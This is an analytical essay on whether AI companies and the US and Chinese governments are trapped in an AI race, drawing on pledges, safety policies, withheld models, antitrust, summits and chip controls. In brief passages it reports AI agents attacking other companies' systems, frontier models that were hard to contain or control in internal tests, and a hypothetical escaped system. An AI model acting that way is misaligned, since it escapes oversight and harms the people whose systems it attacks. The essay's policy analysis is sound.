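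AI researchers have answered something close to the first question. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Roussel and his coauthors used for their estimate of the risk, also included a question about what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of falling behind. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Many of these researchers therefore didn't want a slowdown even when it wouldn't put anyone at a competitive disadvantage. Their answers predate the incidents and the acceleration that changed Amodei's mind, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

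A clear public preference would show whether a president could expect support at home for signing a treaty, or for slowing down without one. It wouldn't establish which game governments are playing, because presidents may weigh the outcomes differently from voters.

### Who is to blame for a race

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry's power, objects to stories that make AI seem to advance under its own momentum, on a course that looks inevitable. It also calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI firms, because it wins them government support. Its objection is to the arms race in particular, but a similar one applies to multipolar traps in general. In Alexander's account nobody is in charge, which a company in the race may find convenient. The company can say that its rivals leave it no choice and that it therefore isn't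 to blame. Since every rival can say the same, nobody seems to be at fault for the harm.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition of a trap, because a party in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting but can still choose not to. Steve made $299 a month by switching off his filter, and losing that money is a weaker excuse than having no choice. A company has a better excuse if holding back would ruin it and its rivals would soon build the same system anyway. The excuse is worse if the company has a long lead, or if its decision to speed up leads others to do the same. There are only a few frontier developers, so each has more influence on the race than any one of a thousand fish farmers has on the lake.

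One defense of the framing is that replacing the people in charge may achieve little if their successors face the same incentives, so it helps to direct attention to rules that would bind everyone. A company's response to such rules also tests whether the trap excuses its behaviour. Schelling's hockey player went without a helmet but said that nobody would mind if the league required one. A company in the same position should welcome a rule that restrains it and its competitors equally. If it fights that rule, the trap no longer excuses it, because it is helping to keep the trap in place.

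The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because a company may have honest objections to a particular rule. SB 1047, for example, was a state law that could not have stopped AI work in China, so a company had little competitive reason to oppose it unless it feared Chinese rivals. Companies are therefore also responsible for the accuracy of what they say about China. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI in 2017, telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

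Blame can also help enforce a rule. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, enforcement depended on students paying to penalize people who gave little. The students might not have paid if they had believed those people had no choice.

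## What AI companies have pledged and done

If AI companies are in a multipolar trap, each company's safety decisions would depend on what its rivals do. A company would tend to abandon a pledge that puts it at a disadvantage because its rivals haven't matched it, and to welcome a rule that binds them all. If the trap is an assurance game, the company would also hold back once it trusted its rivals to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still race, because it would gain by racing while they held back.

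Other explanations cover much of the same behavior. A company may simply want profit and would build just as fast without rivals. Its investors may demand growth whatever its managers think. Or its founders may believe that the world will be safer if they build advanced AI first. Sam Altman expressed this belief in May 2015, seven months before he and Elon Musk founded OpenAI. In an email to Musk that later came out in litigation, he wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

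| Explanation | If rivals hold back | If rivals race | If a rule would bind everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Welcomes it |
| Assurance game | Holds back | Races | Welcomes it for the reassurance |
| Profit or investor pressure | Races | Races | Resists it, unless it costs rivals more |
| Belief in being first | Races until it has a safe lead | Races | Welcomes it if it protects the lead |

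All of these explanations predict that a company will race when its rivals do. Rivals have been racing for most of the time since 2023, so most of what companies have done since then doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The informative cases are those where a company faced a rule that also applied to its rivals, or slowed down when its rivals had not.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

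In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, none of which required them to slow down. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised to test their models before release, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run it.

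Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That last result is weaker evidence of corner-cutting than it looks. Wang and her coauthors scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero. Companies also have a selfish reason to guard their weights, since a thief could hand the model to a competitor. The spread of scores is more interesting, because a pressure that every company feels equally can't explain why some scored so much higher than others. But several of the 16 companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, weren't competing to build frontier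 models.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy with thresholds beyond which it would consider the risks intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. A company that kept this promise could fall behind its competitors.

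By 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Musk's xAI published a draft on time, promised a revision within three months and took about six. Publishing a policy is easy, but the harder part of the promise depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself, and each company also decides whether it has crossed them.

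### Exceptions for less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

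The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause works well for dangers such as biological weapons. Someone who wants help making one will use whichever model gives it, so OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm once a model without safeguards is available. The reasoning works less well for a model that might escape human control, because a second such model adds another chance of disaster. In the game between two countries, joining a race that the rival had already started was worthwhile only if the second racer added little danger, and OpenAI's clause relies on the same assumption.

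The clause is what one would expect from a company in a multipolar trap, but it describes what OpenAI might do and is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard. Google made a related point the same year in its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes some of its safeguards as industry-wide recommendations that would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them.

Anthropic has gone furthest in withdrawing a costly promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place beforehand. It removed that promise in February 2026, arguing in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science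 officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes regular risk reports. It says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

This event matches the behavior expected in a multipolar trap more closely than any other in the record. Anthropic dropped an expensive pledge, gave its rivals' conduct as a reason, and described what it would do if all the companies acted together. But it also gave reasons unrelated to rivals, such as the difficulty of telling from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Earlier that month it had raised $30 billion from investors, and a company under pressure from investors would have good reason to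 blame its competitors instead. The new condition for delay also suits founders who believe they should be first, because Anthropic would have to wait only when it is in the lead.

In *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Dace reports that Anthropic made the same argument again in an essay on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic was itself speeding up that process. By its own figures, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products, up from low single digits in early 2025.

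### Nine hours in September

Early in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

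A few days later, on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for pacing. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), it appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

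Companies in a multipolar trap should welcome a proposal for joint restraint, and these did, but agreeing with an essay did not commit them to anything. Musk had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in March 2023, two weeks after he registered xAI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Trent thinks slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier from new competitors.

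That evening, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they were trying to capture their regulators or influence an election. A company that slowed down alone would have shown that it was serious, but one that refused might be sincere but trapped by competition. Martin sees the companies this way in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He thinks they see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

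Martin also describes pressure from shareholders, which would exist even without a rival. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Even a chief executive who wanted to slow down would have to explain the decision to shareholders.

Altman called Amodei's first proposal, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

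### When agreeing is illegal

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise among AI companies to release better models more slowly looks much like such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense, holding that a belief that competition is dangerous can't justify suppressing it. The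 case for slowing AI releases rests on a similar belief, so good intentions may not protect companies that agree to do it.

The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Similar conduct, such as executives praising the same essay on the same day, is not enough by itself, and companies may lawfully lobby the government together for regulation.

Antitrust law obstructs some kinds of restraint much more than others. A company can slow down alone or lobby for a law that slows everyone, but it takes a legal risk if it offers to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. That offer would be the most useful of the three in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it were confident that the others would.

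Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. That is true of measures a company can take by itself, such as admitting evaluators, but not of a shared limit on the pace of development. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators instead. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share safety research or agree on tests. It wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did, and only Congress could change that.

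The legal obstacle is real, but it explains little of what happened before September 2026, because no company had offered its rivals a binding slowdown and then had it blocked by lawyers.

### Four layers of control

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

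1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
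4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and said it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The 2023 commitments had no comparable system for checking whether a company's safeguards worked. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so outsiders may find it just as hard as Wang and her coauthors did to tell who is keeping the promises.

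Trump opposed slowing AI development, and the accord puts no limit on its speed. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

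A company could sign this accord for any of the motives in the table. Signing requires little of a company, every major American rival also signed, and refusing would have offended the president. Basu's account of the rest of that day suggests that the signatures changed little. OpenAI introduced products meant to act more independently and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

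### Models that stayed inside

Some AI companies have withheld finished models from the public, which is a greater sacrifice than signing a pledge. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos because of safety concerns. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

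These decisions are evidence against the crudest version of the trap, in which competition forces every company to sell whatever it has. They fit the profit explanation better than they seem to. OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems that summer, and a model that might do so again is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A company also loses little by shelving one version if a better one is nearly ready.

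A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It said many employees no longer believed that anyone could release the strongest models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

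A company that kept a model internal would lose revenue without falling behind its competitors. It might even move further ahead, because they couldn't study the model or train their own on its answers. Anthropic responded to the report by saying that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Whether companies are restraining themselves depends on what they train and how they use it internally.

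### What Anthropic did alone

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI and listed steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes them in more detail. The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
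| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Lets METR assess its models and safety practices |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of employees inside each company | Has begun working with them |
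| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model may help to improve the next | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety and security but not to make future models more capable. How much this slows development depends on how often the company finishes a new model. A company that finished one every 90 days could still use each model to help build the next for 76 days. A 60-day wait would reduce that to 30 days, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to zero.

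The delay to the next model is a bigger concession. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and perhaps half of a lead over OpenAI or Google. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January.

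Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals do. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

This was roughly what Sacks had dared the companies to do. It is hard to reconcile with a strict prisoner's dilemma, since no rival had agreed to a matching delay. It fits the model by Roussel and his coauthors, in which a leader who fears disaster enough may pause while the laggard races. Since February, Anthropic's policy has promised a delay in that situation. The delay is also consistent with the founders' belief that they should be first, as long as it is shorter than the company's lead.

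The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of pressure to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. The gap doesn't distinguish between these two pressures. A company in a multipolar trap would also accept a longer wait under a law that bound its rivals than it would alone.

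Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, or may have been relieved that the steps were so modest, but they evidently didn't punish the company for them. However, Anthropic had completed a record $81 billion share sale eleven days earlier, so it no longer needed to persuade anyone to buy those shares when it announced the delay.

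### Who should set the pace

The political writer Dave Karpf had objected in September to letting Amodei decide any of this. Anthropic was winning the race, and Karpf argued that a leading company shouldn't shape the rules for its own industry, however sincere its chief executive. Amodei wanted the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did, which would burden its competitors more. Anthropic could also revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient.

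Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, arguing that they wouldn't be independent if Anthropic's backers paid them as much as Anthropic's engineers. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, he says, they would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

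METR's first findings partly test Karpf's argument. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was probably much of the reason. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked everyone to slow down, but it also supported his claim that AI was accelerating its own development, so METR didn't have to contradict the company. Evidence against Karpf would be much stronger if an evaluator reported a broken promise and kept its access.

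Amodei's second essay replies to this kind of criticism with the "race to the top", the idea that competitors will copy a careful company to avoid losing staff and customers to it. He says this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The evaluators are a good example so far, since within days of Anthropic committing to them, its largest rival had promised to do the same. A rival copying the six-week delay would support Amodei's view more strongly, but the announcement is too recent for its effect on competitors to be clear.

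Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic draws other companies into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better safety practices. He does not think this is worth it, because he believes even the best safety practices are still far from good enough. He adds that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for its principles, this may be misleading evidence, because candidates who want to fit in there have a reason to say so.

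Karpf and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Both want the government to require outside monitoring, and Amodei's proposed testers could block a model over its maker's objections. They disagree mainly about how involved the companies should be in writing the requirement.

### Rules for everyone

The best available way to separate the explanations is to look at how companies treat laws that would also bind their competitors. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported it. Fear of Chinese competitors could explain the opposition, but it can't explain why companies facing the same Chinese competitors disagreed. They must have differed about the danger, the bill or what they stood to gain.

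By 2026 more AI companies were asking for federal law. On June 2 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines. The same month Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and Amodei said the company intended to back it with substantial money.

Political donations are better evidence of what AI companies want than their policy blueprints, and these donations have gone to groups with different aims. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political committee that has campaigned against state AI laws and says it wants a single national standard. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI rules. A company might prefer one national standard to fifty state laws because it is trapped by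 competition, or because it expects the national standard to be weak.

Amodei has taken positions that are hard to explain as an attempt to shelter Anthropic from the law. He wants states to remain free to go further than a federal bill in most areas, and he says that obeying the bill shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. His proposals also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company that only wanted an advantage over smaller competitors would be unlikely to exempt them. Smaller labs have, however, resented the government's decision to keep private the voluntary framework that came out of an August meeting of the largest companies at the White House, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

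If Congress adopted his fifth principle, it would set Anthropic back more than his other principles would. A capability threshold stops the first company to reach it, while those behind can keep catching up until they reach it too. A leading company that wanted only profit, or only to be first, should resist such a rule unless it expected to pass the safety tests sooner than its rivals. Anthropic might well expect that, and Amodei still wants to keep the American lead over China. He hasn't said where the threshold should be. Once legislators have to set a number, each company will have to choose whether to lobby for one that would stop it.

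## What governments have done

Almost every explanation predicts that governments, like companies, will race when their rivals do, so their response to proposed agreements is better evidence of why they race. A government in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would want a treaty that bound everyone. A government that expected to win and saw little danger would refuse the treaty even if inspectors could guarantee that everyone obeyed it. The United States and China may also be in different positions, in which case they are not in a symmetrical race.

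### Four summits and no obligations

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. The series began at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul and Paris, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). New Delhi hosted a further summit in February 2026.

| Summit | What governments signed | Signatories | Notable refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None |
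| Seoul, May 2024 | A ministers' statement promising work on shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with voluntary initiatives | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |

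None of these texts was binding, so a government gave up little by signing. China did not sign the Seoul statement in 2024 but signed the Paris one in 2025, while the United States did the reverse. China's choices do not show whether it was racing in either year.

The ministers in Seoul came closest to producing something an agreement could use, because they hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit. Agreed thresholds could have helped, as a known threshold did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but the Paris statement contained none. By then Donald Trump was president, and his vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain objected instead that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security.

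Governments have written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened it for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the Biden administration signed. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security and puts no limit on how capable AI may become. Governments can evidently agree to bind themselves when doing so gives rivals no advantage, but multipolar traps involve commitments that would give rivals an advantage.

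### A leader with little reason to sign

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development, reporters asked Trump about slowing it down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He said guardrails were possible, but that the people asking for them were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

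A government in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to respond differently. In the earlier game between two countries, winning was worth 100, losing 0, joint restraint 60 and a catastrophe −200. A president who saw no risk of catastrophe would prefer racing to joint restraint if he thought his country had more than a 60 percent chance of winning. A president who put that chance at 80 percent would prefer a treaty only if he thought the risk of catastrophe was more than about 7 percent. The country that is behind, with a 20 percent chance of winning, would prefer joint restraint even if the technology were perfectly safe.

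Xi Jinping's public position is what one would expect from the country that is behind in AI. At the White House on September 24, he said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He may well fear the technology, but he could have said the same if he only wanted to slow down a stronger rival. Earlier that day, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

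Each government had also dismissed talk of slowing down as a ploy to help the other. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while China's leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to give America one, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Asia Times reported before the summit that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared it was losing. This is a serious obstacle in an assurance game, because an offer of restraint can't reassure a rival that takes it for a trick or a sign of weakness.

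### What the hotline can do

The US and Chinese governments had been moving toward talks since Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", as quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. After Xi's visit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements used nearly the same words, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) used Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council called the technology AI.

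A hotline could prevent a war that neither side wants. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese power companies, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could keep Beijing from retaliating. Both countries would gain from that even if they were racing as fast as they could, so the hotline doesn't show that either is willing to slow down.

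The channel also depends on governments being willing to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that reported an escaped system would be admitting a failure and revealing how advanced its AI was. It would have the least reason to hide an incident its rival was about to discover anyway.

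Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a more mundane problem with the dialogue. In both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack the authority to make policy, and the officials with authority lack the expertise. At least nine American agencies and offices have some part in governing frontier AI, and none clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China.

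Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulation to control or suppress the technology.

Bessent gave a more specific account of what Trump and Xi had agreed about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said the ban on autonomy applied to "major military actions", which would exclude many drones. The agreement extends one that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control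 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Military autonomy may be an assurance game even if frontier AI development is not. Neither president gains much from a machine that can start a war without his approval, and each has more reason to keep humans involved if he thinks the other will too. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. The two countries can therefore cooperate on weapons and accidents without becoming more willing to limit how quickly they improve their models.

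### Selling chips and withholding them

The United States has done much more to slow China than to slow itself. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These controls are the nearest real-world equivalent of the sabotage in Root's model, in which each country does best by holding the other back. China has similar leverage through its control over rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. The Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over rare earths unresolved.

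Until November, the controls had a large gap because Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails the same day.

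The rule could slow China considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Parekh notes that Washington and the American labs acted in the same month against smuggled chips and against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs. He estimates the American lead at nine months after these measures, compared with three to six months before.

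American policy has been less consistent than these restrictions suggest. In May, according to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump would let China buy certain chips, while a House committee was advancing a bill to tighten allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Under license, China can still buy the H200, which Bessent calls Nvidia's second-tier chip. A government that believed the first country with superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival any chips that helped. The sales make more sense if Washington sees AI mainly as an industry in which it wants to stay ahead and keep its customers.

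How the controls affect safety depends on what each side does next. Amodei hopes that American companies would use a longer lead to work on safety, but Trump has rejected a slowdown, so the companies might use it to develop AI faster instead. China may also conclude that the United States wants to dominate it, and respond by hurrying to build its own chips, which would make this a security dilemma.

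### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published plans support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that it wasn't racing to AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy set no date for AGI or superintelligence.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government's plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is pursuing AGI. A government can benefit from such projects without announcing a race, and it could also decide to stop them. China's plans show what the government wants to emphasize, but they don't rule out a race by its companies or a secret program.

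Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 percent in 2025, to $98 billion, and puts private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The totals are close, but the American figure leaves out public money and may not count the same things. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China also plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years and to reach 9,800 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. The companies that run the world's largest data centers, most of them American, were expected to spend about as much in 2026 alone, $527 billion according to Chatham House.

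China's shortage of compute is clearer, although estimates of its size vary widely. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures the power capacity of data centers of every kind. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI looked only at the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI made two comparisons. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to compare one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total compute of the chips each company produces.

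| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power capacity of all data centers, end of 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| Share of compute in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute at one leading AI site | Colossus 2 | Horinger, with 7% as much | 14 to 1 |
| Compute of the leading chip designer's output | Nvidia | Huawei, with 4% as much | 25 to 1 |

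The first ratio probably makes China look too strong, because many data centers don't run AI and Huawei's chips do less computing for the same electricity. The last ratio makes China look too weak, because Chinese companies also use chips from Nvidia and Huawei's domestic competitors. Electricity may be China's best chance of narrowing the gap. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies it as China's main advantage. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use but doesn't increase their supply. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

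None of this shows that China isn't trying, since a country racing as hard as it could would also be short of compute if its rival refused to sell it chips. The H200 is better evidence because China is allowed to buy it. Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders, as China tried to build its own chip industry, and Hart also reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips they could get under license. China is giving up compute now to become independent later. That choice makes sense for a government that expects a long competition or doesn't trust the United States to keep selling, but it would be strange for one that expected superintelligence within two years and thought it would decide everything.

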